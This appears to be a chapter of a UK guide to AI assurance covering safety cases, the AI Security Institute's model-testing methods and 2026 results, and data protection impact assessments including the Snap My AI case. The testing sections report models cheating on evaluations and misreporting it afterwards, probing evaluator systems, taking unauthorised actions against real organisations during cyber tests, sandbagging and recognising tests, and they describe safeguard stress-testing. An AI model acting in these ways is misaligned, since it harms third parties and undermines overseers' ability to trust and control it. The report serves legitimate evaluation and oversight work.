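Critics doubt that anyone can write a convincing safety case for a technology whose hazards are still largely unknown. Offshore engineers have decades of accident reports on fires, leaks and falling loads, while frontier developers have a few years of experience with models that change every few months. The near-zero scores for finding new kinds of risk suggest that the concern is justified. Defenders reply that ordinary test reports have the same gap, but it is harder to see. In a safety case, the developer has to state that it has considered every important route to harm, which invites outsiders to name one it missed. This makes gaps in knowledge easier to see but does not fill them, so a safety case for a frontier model should have a short expiry date and a list of events that would reopen it.

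A board that reads "73 per cent" may take it for a measurement, although it is the product of five guesses. Barrett and colleagues had difficulties with their own estimates, which supports this objection to using numbers. The figures are still useful for comparing branches, since the third claim in the small case would remain the weakest whether its doubt were 10 or 25 per cent. It would be sensible to show the board the range and the main reasons for doubt instead of a single figure.

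The most serious objection to safety cases is that developers write them for their own models. Developers want to release their models, and people who set out to show that something is safe tend to find that it is. For example, an RAF Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. They missed the hazard that probably caused the fire.

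The usual reply is that developers should not judge their own safety cases. The regulator for offshore platforms can reject a safety case and keep the platform shut. No UK regulator has that power over frontier AI. AISI can criticise a safety case that a developer chooses to share, but cannot reject it. Until that changes, the most useful questions for a developer are who tried to prove the case wrong, how long they had, and what the company changed as a result.

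## How the AI Security Institute tests a model

AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its website says some of its senior technical staff came from companies whose models it tests, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They know how developers build these models, although their background could raise doubts about how hard they will press former colleagues.

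The tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, show most of the process. AISI tested the model before release, published its results on cyber attacks, and later tested a newer version, which did noticeably better.

### Getting access

AISI cannot compel a developer to hand over a model before release. In September 2025, it described its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. It announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind that December, and in May 2026 it began a partnership with Microsoft that includes testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic has given AISI several models before release, but Google gave it Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release.

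AISI does some of its testing with the US government. The two countries' institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and later that year they evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) while Moonshot was still preparing to release the model's weights. Kimi K3 was already available to the public, and AISI needs no special agreement to test a model that anyone can use.

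An access agreement also has to settle what the testers can see and switch off. Testing with the safeguards on shows what an ordinary customer could get the model to do, while testing with them off shows what it could do for someone who had defeated them or stolen the weights. AISI tested a later model, Claude Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards disabled, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

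Testers also want to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* excludes GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from one analysis because the researchers lacked full access to the models' reasoning. Anyone relying on an AISI result should check which version AISI tested, and on what terms.

### Choosing models and risks

AISI cannot test every model. In October 2024 it described the computing power used in training as one rough guide to which systems might be dangerous, but admitted that this guide could miss some dangerous systems. It also tests models after release, partly to build a baseline for comparing new ones.

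The UK government factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025) lists the main areas of testing as cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence. In biology and chemistry, the concern is that a model could supply the expertise a would-be attacker lacks. Autonomy tests check for abilities that would make a model hard to control, such as copying itself to other computers or breaking out of its sandbox, the sealed environment in which testers run it. Work on human influence covers effects on society, for example whether a chatbot changes people's political views or discloses that it is a machine when asked.

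AISI also studies safeguards that developers apply during training. In October 2026 it reported on leaving dangerous material out of the training data for open-weight models that work with proteins. This safeguard was effective and did little damage to the models' other abilities, but it might not survive fine-tuning, the further training that anyone can carry out once the weights are public.

### The kinds of test

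AISI uses several kinds of test, because a model that answers questions about an attack may still be unable to carry one out.

| Kind of test | What the testers do | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Put hundreds of questions to the model and score the answers automatically | Whether the model has specialist knowledge | Knowledge is not the same as practical ability, and the answers may have been in the training data |
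| Long agent task | Give the model tools and a goal, and let it work through many steps | Whether it can finish a job without help | The score depends heavily on the tools, time and money allowed |
| Simulated network | Build a small company's computer network with known flaws, and let the model attack it | Whether it can link many steps into a whole attack | The network may have no defenders |
| Study with people | Compare people who have the model with people who do not | How much the model adds to what people can already do | Slow, expensive and often too small |
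| Safeguard stress test | Try to make the protected model help with forbidden requests | How much skill and effort it takes to get through | A more patient attacker may still succeed |
| Behaviour test | Put the model where it could overstep its instructions, and watch | Whether it tends to do so | The model may suspect a test |

Studies with people come closest to measuring the harm that matters, but when they are small, their results are very uncertain. Suppose 15 of 50 novices plan a laboratory procedure correctly with the model's help, against 9 of 50 who have only a search engine. The model seems to add 12 percentage points, but with groups this small the true effect could lie anywhere between a loss of about 5 points and a gain of about 29. AISI has run much larger experiments on how conversational AI persuades people, which *Science* published in December 2025. It is harder to include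 that many participants when each one needs a laboratory.

In a safeguard test, the tester poses as a user the model should refuse. The tester records whether any forbidden request succeeds, how long that took and how much expertise it required. A method that works for almost any forbidden request is much more serious than one that works once. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique for producing such general methods against the best-defended systems. A developer's statement that nobody has broken its safeguards is therefore weak evidence unless someone capable has tried to break them. AISI also stress-tests the monitors that AI companies run on their own models.

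Behaviour tests are the hardest to interpret. In September 2026 AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks plant malicious code in software that others will install. OpenAI's own tests with tempting shortcuts had suggested the opposite trend. Both findings may be correct, because the scenarios differed. But a customer who had seen only OpenAI's result would have had too much confidence in the model.

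### Drawing out a model's full ability

Evaluators try to bring out everything a model can do, which they call elicitation. They write better prompts, give the model several attempts, and put it inside a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and keep track of its work. They also let it use more computing, which they measure in tokens, the words and parts of words it reads and writes.

The token budget can change a test's conclusion. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt in its historical comparisons of cyber tasks, but up to 100 million on its simulated networks. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was still improving at the higher limit. A run of that length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, so a well-funded criminal could afford far more tokens.

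AISI keeps the lower cap so that it can compare old and new models fairly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, without the cap, the newest models succeed too often for researchers to calculate a trend. A capped score helps measure progress, but a developer should not use it in a safety case as an upper limit on a model's capability.

### Scoring and catching cheats

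In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag". A program can check the flag instantly. On a simulated network, researchers count how many steps of the attack the model completes. Written answers are harder to mark, and evaluators often use another language model as the judge, which makes errors of its own.

A model can submit a correct flag without solving the task, by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the scoring software. AISI used a language model as a monitor to check the records of its cyber tests for such behaviour, and found that every model in the study had tried to cheat at least some of the time. The monitor can miss cases, so the true rates may be higher.

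One task was impossible because the testers had set it up wrongly. The model persisted, running code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. AISI therefore has people review the transcripts behind all its published capability results, and to its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated those results. This review is a good safeguard but slow, and AISI warns that faster release schedules may leave outside testers too little time for it.

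### Inspect

AISI runs evaluations with Inspect, a software framework that it made freely available in April 2024. An Inspect evaluation has three main parts: a set of tasks, a "solver" that passes each task to the model along with any instructions and tools, and a "scorer" that marks the result. The software records each run, so another team can look at what the model did as well as its final mark.

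A deployer can use it too. The appliance shop from the first section could write 200 customer conversations, connect its assistant as the solver, and have a scorer search each reply for another customer's address. When the supplier changes the model, staff can rerun the same conversations and compare the results.

AISI has since added a library of ready-made evaluations, sandboxing tools, and Inspect Scout, which helps researchers analyse transcripts. These tools make evaluations easier to repeat but don't ensure their quality. If a supplier says it "tested with Inspect", the buyer knows which software it used but still needs to see the tasks, the scoring rules and the number of attempts. Using Inspect also doesn't mean that AISI approved the product.

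### Who sees the results

AISI shares its results with the developer and within government. The developer can then fix a weakness before release, add a safeguard, or disagree and release the model anyway, since AISI has no power to block it. AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that it was not seeking to "mandate requirements" for developers and wanted to contribute to industry standards instead.

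The public sees much less. AISI says that until December 2025 it shared its results mainly with government and the companies. That month it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), its first public overview of two years of testing. No later edition has appeared, but AISI published far more on individual models in 2026.

Withholding some details is reasonable because a full account of a broken safeguard would help the next attacker, and published tasks can end up in the training data of future models. But outsiders then cannot tell whether a missing result was reassuring, alarming or never produced. A deployer should not assume that AISI cleared a model just because it has published nothing against it.

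### What the 2026 tests found

Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of attempts at AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025.

A harder test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 computers. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before it reached that equipment.

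These networks are easier to attack than many real ones because no defenders respond to the attack and the model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly protected company networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

AISI measures the pace of change by estimating how long its tasks would take a human expert, then finding the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, just before the *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

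The direction seems clear, but the exact rate is uncertain. Only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can't measure how much further the model's abilities extend. AISI is building harder tests.

### How far open-weight models trail

A developer can monitor a closed model, ban users and withdraw it, but can do none of this once people have copied a model's weights. Defenders can therefore use the time before an open-weight model matches a closed one to prepare. In July 2026, AISI estimated this delay at 4 to 7 months for cyber attacks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

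AISI ran two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well at every level of difficulty as closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind. On The Last Ones, which AISI ran ten times per model, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier.

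The headline range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the leading closed model even when it was new. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also made no special effort to bring out the open models' best performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

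Price may matter to attackers as much as capability. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. The open models' safeguards did little to hinder the testers. When DeepSeek's model occasionally refused, the testers asked again.

AISI's figure describes how long open models took to match closed ones from before April's large jump, not how soon they will match Mythos Preview. In an early indication of that timing, TechInformed reported that Kimi K3, given initial access to the network, completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so. The Decoder noted that Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, and that its safeguards did not block such work. The one-in-ten success rate matters less to an attacker who can keep trying.

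### How to read a result of zero

Suppose a model fails all 60 attempts at a dangerous task. The developer might report a success rate of 0 per cent, but the model could still succeed occasionally. If its true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

After 60 straight failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 4.9 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If it were any higher, 60 straight failures would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of this limit. It takes 299 straight failures to bring the limit below 1 per cent.

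A 4.9 per cent success rate is not negligible when attempts are easy to repeat. Someone who made another 60 independent attempts at that rate would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

The bound assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is not true of many evaluations. If the 60 attempts were really five tries at each of 12 tasks, and the model always fails a given task for the same reason, the testers have only 12 independent results and the limit rises to 22 per cent. The bound also applies only to the test conditions. It does not limit how often the model could succeed with better tools or a larger token budget, or if it was deliberately holding back during the test.

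The Cooling Tower results show why a score of zero should be interpreted carefully. Mythos Preview failed the test, but a newer version that AISI received later solved it in 3 of 10 attempts. If AISI had also given the earlier version ten attempts, ten failures would have been compatible with a true success rate of up to 26 per cent. Three successes in ten are compatible with a rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. The newer version was probably better, but the samples are too small to show by how much.

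The same caution applies to The Last Ones, where the score rose from 3 successes in 10 attempts to 6 in 10. Two models that each had a 45 per cent chance of succeeding on each attempt would differ by at least three successes in about a quarter of such comparisons.

### When the model or the test changes

The newer version of Mythos Preview kept the same name, so the name alone does not show which version AISI tested. AISI noted that later versions of a model can change the institute's estimates as much as a new model can. An evaluation report should give the exact version and date, and a deployer should ask the supplier whether the model on sale is the one AISI tested. Even if it is, the supplier may have added tools or removed limits since the test.

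AISI has also had to change its own methods. During cyber tests in July 2026, some models went beyond the simulated network and acted against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given them internet access because a real attacker would have it. Forkast reported 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

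AISI published a report on the incident on 4 August and paused its most dangerous cyber tests. In the week of 1 October it was ready to resume most of its evaluation work, with tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring of each run, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the pause. The new controls were necessary, but cutting off the internet removes something a real attacker would have, so the tests may underestimate what a model can do.

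### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises that it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or hide an ability. Hiding an ability is called sandbagging. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models can sometimes sandbag when told to, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). This does not show that they do so unprompted.

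Test environments often contain clues that they are tests. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox and tried to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

Newer models also consider more often whether they are being evaluated. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, AISI reported that several of the properties that help people oversee AI systems were weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wrote in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence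 & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of the changes were happening faster than they had expected.

The model did not necessarily behave differently in all of those 96 per cent of runs, because it may consider the possibility that it is being tested and then carry on as it would have anyway. Anthropic used a stricter measure in its own audits, counting only cases where the suspicion appeared to influence a real choice, and arrived at 43 per cent. The two figures come from different tests and can't be compared directly. Neither shows whether suspicion made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, posted on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objected that Anthropic had said little about this.

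A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. AISI investigated the July incident by rebuilding the test as a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often decided, for unsound reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said real people would be harmed when the researchers asked it directly. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often.

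The researchers therefore recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning suggests that it thought the situation was not real. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspected a test, unless the developer can show that the model behaves the same way when it does not suspect one.

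## Assessing the risks to people's data and rights

AISI's model tests cannot show what will happen when a company connects a model to its customers' records, so the company has to assess that itself. If the records contain personal data, the law usually requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before the system goes live. A DPIA is the closest the UK has to a compulsory risk assessment for AI, but it covers only the harm that using people's data can cause.

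The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforced this law until 30 September 2026, when a new Information Commission took over its functions and powers, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The new body publishes as the Information Commission's Office, also abbreviated to ICO.

### When the law requires a DPIA

Article 35 of the UK GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing of personal data that is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. Processing means almost anything an organisation can do with data, including storing it or sending it to a supplier. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A controller that fails to comply can be fined up to £8.7 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is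 higher.

The Article mentions new technologies in particular, and always requires a DPIA for three kinds of processing: extensive automated profiling that leads to significant decisions, large-scale use of sensitive data, and large-scale monitoring of public places. The ICO's list adds innovative technology when combined with another risk factor, such as vulnerable users.

Most advanced AI systems that use personal data meet the test, and in its guidance on AI the ICO expects this in the vast majority of cases. One reason is that people type things into chatbots that a form wouldn't ask for. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, accepted that its chatbot might receive details of users' health, sexuality, religion and politics, which the law calls "special category data" and protects more strictly than other personal data. A model that writes product descriptions from a catalogue handles no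 personal data, so it doesn't need a DPIA.

A company that believes its safeguards make a system safe must still carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), because that is where it has to show that they do. If it decides that the processing was unlikely to be high-risk even without those safeguards, it should record its reasons.

### The steps in order

Suppose an energy company plans an AI assistant that will handle 200,000 customer conversations a month. The assistant can look up customers' addresses, bills and debts, and search a register of customers who depend on medical equipment at home.

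The company first describes the processing. A good way is to trace one message from the customer's phone to its deletion, noting every organisation that receives it, how long each keeps it and who can read it. Under the ICO's non-binding guidance, the description should cover the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing. The scope includes how many people it affects and how sensitive their data is.

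The company then assesses necessity and proportionality by considering whether the assistant will achieve its purpose and whether the company could reasonably achieve the same result in another way. This step often produces the cheapest safeguards. For example, the assistant does not need the medical register to explain a bill, so the company can disconnect it. The company also records its lawful basis for using the data, what it will tell customers, and how it protects data sent abroad.

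The company then identifies risks to people, which differ from risks to the company. The assistant might reveal one customer's address to another, invent a debt, or pressure someone who is ill. The ICO expects the company to consider all the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights, not only privacy. The company must take advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, and seek customers' views where appropriate.

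The company then needs to identify safeguards for each risk and note how far each safeguard reduces it. It may consider cost. It should also record which measures it rejected and why, so that an outsider can see whether it dismissed a better option too quickly.

The company next rates the residual risk. If that is still high, Article 36 requires it to consult the ICO before the processing starts. The ICO applies this duty to the risk that remains after safeguards, as it did in the Snap case, although the article refers to processing that would be high-risk "in the absence of measures" to reduce the risk. Read literally, that would cover many systems with good safeguards. The ICO normally has eight weeks to reply and can take six more for complex cases, so a company that may need to consult should allow 14 weeks.

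The last step is review, which the law requires when the risk changes. A new model version, a memory feature or access to another database could change the risk. For example, some months after launching its chatbot, Snap let users send it voice notes, which gave the company a new kind of data to assess.

### When the model comes from a supplier

The energy company remains the controller when it buys the model, and must carry out the DPIA. The supplier is normally a processor, which handles data only on the controller's instructions and must help with the assessment. In the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) on Snap, the chatbot ran on OpenAI's technology and Microsoft supplied its advertisements, but Snap was the sole controller because it alone decided the purposes and means of processing.

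If the supplier also keeps conversations to train its own models, it becomes a controller for that use because it has decided the purpose itself. The energy company should check the contract and the product settings for this, because a setting that allows training may be on by default.

Only the energy company knows its customers and what its databases contain, but it depends on the supplier to say where prompts are stored, how long they are kept, which subcontractors see them and whether the supplier's staff read them. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (November 2026), a report on AI in online advertising, warned organisations against relying on labels or contractual assurances alone and told them to get evidence of data sources, purposes and controls. The same advice makes sense for an energy company.

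### Whether 20 leaks a month are acceptable

In trials, the energy company finds that the assistant wrongly reveals another person's data in 0.1 per cent of conversations. At 200,000 conversations a month, that is 200 leaks. The company adds a second program that reads each draft reply and blocks any that contain another person's data. This program catches 90 per cent of the leaks, leaving 20 a month, or 240 a year.

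The law does not set an acceptable number of leaks. The company should first ask why the assistant can reach other customers' records. If the company could restrict each conversation to the logged-in customer's account, as the appliance shop did, 20 leaks would be unacceptable because this cheap measure would prevent most of them.

Suppose the company has already done this, and the remaining leaks come from joint accounts, former tenants and old notes on the wrong file. The content of the leaks matters more than the total. Perhaps 18 of the 20 reveal a name or an old meter reading, while two reveal a current address or a medical need. The company may reasonably accept the 18, but it still has to record each one as a data breach and may have to report some.

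The two serious leaks are harder to rate. The chance of a customer causing one in any given conversation is only 1 in 100,000, but the service will produce about 24 a year. If one in 100 of those leads to serious harm, such as a violent former partner finding someone, the chance of at least one such case in a year is about 21 per cent. The ICO's suggested matrix treats serious harm as a low risk when it is remote and as a high risk when it is reasonably possible. The company could therefore rate the risk as low if it assesses one conversation, or high if it assesses the whole service.

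The company should rate the risk of the whole service, because the DPIA covers the whole operation. On that basis the residual risk is high, and the company must consult the ICO before launch or reduce the risk further. It could stop the assistant from accessing the accounts of customers who have asked for extra protection, and send those customers to trained staff. That would probably reduce the risk more than improving the blocking program from 90 to 95 per cent.

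The estimate of 20 leaks a month is also very uncertain. If the 0.1 per cent came from five leaks in 5,000 trial conversations, the true number before blocking could be from about 65 to 470 a month, at 95 per cent confidence. If the 90 per cent came from a trial in which the program caught 45 of 50 planted leaks, its true catch rate could be between 78 and 97 per cent. Combining the extremes gives a range from about two leaks a month to about 100, though both estimates are unlikely to be that far out.

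The missed leaks will not be random either. A program that looks for names and postcodes will catch "12 Mill Lane" but may miss "the flat above the chemist", which could be just as useful to someone searching for a former partner. That person will also try repeatedly, whereas the trials may have used only ordinary questions.

Monitoring after launch may not reveal leaks of personal data. If 20 conversations in 200,000 contain a leak, a member of staff who reads 500 at random has only a 5 per cent chance of finding one, and would have to read about 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance. A monthly spot check that finds nothing is therefore almost no evidence that the system isn't leaking data. The company would do better to plant test cases and make it easy for customers to report a leak.

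### Snap's My AI

The ICO's investigation of My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, is the most detailed public example of the regulator examining an AI assessment. Snap began considering the feature in January 2023, launched it for paying subscribers on 27 February and opened it to all UK users on 19 April. Between 1 March and 18 April, about 35 per cent of its average daily users were aged 13 to 17.

Snap had a DPIA before launch, dated 24 February, and revised it three times by the end of May. The ICO informally asked to see it, but Snap replied that it was a "live document" and declined to share it for the time being. The ICO then used its legal powers to demand every version. It received unredacted copies on 5 June and told Snap on 23 June that the company was under investigation.

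On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued Snap a preliminary enforcement notice, which set out provisional findings and gave the company a chance to respond. A final notice would have made Snap stop processing UK users' data for My AI until the ICO had approved a new assessment. John Edwards, then the Information Commissioner, spoke of a "worrying failure", according to The Independent's *UK data watchdog issues Snapchat enforcement notice over AI chatbot*.

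The ICO's provisional findings covered all four parts of the assessment:

- Snap had not clearly explained how it used conversations for advertising, how long it kept each type of data or what sensitive data users were likely to share.
- It had not considered how a generative chatbot differed from an ordinary search box, and so whether people would tell it more.
- It had not assessed the risks of aiming advertisements at teenagers, of handling sensitive data on a large scale, or of users failing to understand how such a new technology used their data.
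- Its first two versions stated that the risks were "compounded" for teenagers but listed no extra safeguards for them. Snap had also credited internal policies with virtually eliminating one risk without describing the policies.

The first four versions each recorded the residual risk to teenagers as "high" and marked it "accepted", which should have led Snap to consult the ICO. Snap said its staff had concluded that the risk was medium but had written it down wrongly, then copied the mistake into three more versions without noticing. The ICO pointed out inconsistencies in Snap's account but accepted it after a senior executive gave a signed statement.

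Snap's fifth version, sent on 22 November 2023, met the requirements. It traced the data step by step through Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft, and gave the retention periods. It assessed seven general risks and explained its ratings of likelihood and severity, which earlier versions had given in single words. It then went through the 15 standards of the ICO's code on children's data. Snap also rewrote the notice that users see when they first open My AI, and later gave parents a switch to turn the chatbot off.

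In its final decision, dated 21 May 2024 and published that June, the ICO found that the fifth version complied with Article 35 and that Snap had not broken Article 36. It took no enforcement action. The ICO did not rule on whether My AI's use of data was lawful, whether Snap kept data for too long or whether Snap's conclusions were right. For example, Snap had concluded that people would be more cautious with My AI than with a search engine. The ICO was satisfied that Snap had considered the question, but expressly did not endorse the answer.

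Even the approved version rated risks inconsistently. Snap rated the risk of showing unsuitable content to teenagers as "probable" and "significant", and so "high". It gave the same two ratings to the risk of handling sensitive data but called the result "medium", before and after its safeguards. An assessor who uses this DPIA as a template should copy its level of detail but check its ratings.

The trade publication Decision Marketing called the outcome a "let off" (*ICO steps up GenAI warning despite Snapchat let off*). The criticism has some merit, because almost nine months passed between My AI's launch and an adequate assessment, and Snap offered the chatbot throughout without being fined. A company racing its competitors might well accept that outcome.

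Stephen Almond, the ICO director who signed the decision, instead described the case as a "warning shot", according to Slaughter and May's *Insights from the ICO's Snap decision on GenAI enforcement*. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons similarly argued that companies should take the case seriously despite the lack of sanctions, and that they can avoid penalties by engaging early. The threat did produce a better assessment and real changes for teenagers, perhaps sooner than a disputed fine would have. But the law requires the assessment before launch, and the regulator will weaken that rule if it forgives every late assessment.

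### Decisions without a human

Separate rules apply when an AI system makes decisions about people without meaningful human involvement. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new Articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Article 22 banned solely automated significant decisions, with narrow exceptions, whereas the new Articles generally allow them if the organisation provides safeguards.

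A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on a person or affects them to a similar degree. Refusing a repayment plan to someone who cannot pay for heating would almost certainly qualify, whereas choosing which help page to show them would not. An organisation that automates a significant decision must:

- give the person information about it;
- let them put their side;
- let them get a human to intervene;
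- let them contest it.

Stricter rules remain for special category data. If the energy company's assistant used the medical register to decide on repayment plans, the company would need either the customer's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest reason and a contract or law that made the decision necessary or permitted it. These conditions are another reason to disconnect the register.

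Under the ICO's draft guidance, people should get more than a general privacy notice. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, the person should receive "decision-specific information about the actual outcome" and learn which aspects of their case influenced it. This is a problem for systems built on language models. They can always write a plausible explanation, but AISI found that models' written reasoning often left out what they had actually done. The energy company should therefore set fixed criteria for repayment plans and log which criteria decided each case.

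The rules do not apply if a human has "meaningful" involvement, so organisations have a reason to exaggerate what their reviewers do. When organisations judge whether involvement is meaningful, the Act requires them to consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Beyond that, a reviewer should at least see the underlying facts, understand the system's weaknesses, and have the time and authority to disagree before the decision takes effect.

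An assessor can use simple figures to test whether the reviewer or the system is making the decisions. A reviewer who handles 420 recommendations in a seven-hour shift has one minute for each, which may be enough to check a meter reading but not to judge whether a family can afford its debts. The company could also add 40 deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue. If the reviewer approves 36 of them, the system is in effect making the decisions, even if the written procedure assigns them to the reviewer.

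### What the ICO found in recruitment

The ICO has examined recruitment tools more closely than any other AI that helps make decisions about people. Between August 2023 and May 2024, it audited companies that develop or provide AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job candidates. It made 296 recommendations and issued 42 advisory notes, according to Hunton's *UK ICO publishes report on audit of AI recruitment tools*. The ICO (2024) announced in November that the companies had accepted or partially accepted every recommendation.

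BCLP's *AI Tools in Recruitment* (2024) describes how some tools guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names. Names are a poor guide to both, so a company that used these guesses to check for bias would be relying on unreliable data. The auditors also found tools that let recruiters filter people by protected characteristics, tools that collected more data than they needed, and companies that had done too little accuracy testing.

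These results are useful but probably too favourable to the industry. The companies took part voluntarily, and those with the most to hide had good reason to refuse. As Inside Privacy's *ICO audit on AI recruitment tools* notes, the audits also left out generative AI and tools that use biometric data, so they reveal little about recruiters who paste CVs into a chatbot. The 296 recommendations vary widely in importance, and companies may have refused important parts of those listed as "partially accepted".

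A second ICO report on recruitment, in March 2026, examined employers. Many said a human reviewed the system's output, but the reviews were often superficial or inconsistent, according to Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon*. Software was therefore making decisions about applicants without their knowledge. An employer that uses software this way may owe every rejected applicant the four safeguards above, and won't have provided any of them.

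### Action against developers in 2025 and 2026

The ICO has mostly dealt with the large developers through supervision. In 2025 it set up a programme covering 11 of them, chosen for their risk of breaking the rules, their UK market share and their use of higher-risk training data. Stan (2026) reported in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that by October 2026 ten had changed their practices or promised to. The ten were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, DeepSeek, Cohere and Stability AI. The changes should make it clearer to people what happens to their data and easier for them to exercise their rights.

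The eleventh was xAI. The ICO paused its supervision of the company after opening a formal investigation into its Grok chatbot, and that investigation was still under way in October. The ICO has also intervened over particular products. In *Millions of UK AI users* (2026), published in January, it reported changes to generative AI services from Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, and said its work had stopped data processing until organisations could meet their legal obligations.

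The ICO says it is monitoring whether the ten companies keep their promises, which are weaker than orders. It also concluded that current training practices still make it hard for developers to comply with data protection law, and has raised this with the government. A deployer that buys a leading model should not assume that the regulator has approved how the developer trained it.

### The AI code and the guidance on agents

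Much of the ICO's detailed advice on AI is still unfinished. The table shows how each text stood in late 2026.

| Text | Standing | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 35 and 36 of the UK GDPR, on DPIAs and consultation | In force | Binding |
| Articles 22A to 22D, on automated decisions | In force since 5 February 2026 | Binding |
| ICO guidance on how to do a DPIA | Published | Advisory, but the ICO judged Snap against it |
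| Updated guidance on automated decisions | Draft; consultation closed on 29 May 2026 | None yet, but a good sign of the ICO's views |
| Statutory code on AI and automated decisions | In preparation | None yet |
| Guidance on AI agents | Call for evidence closed on 20 November 2026 | None yet |

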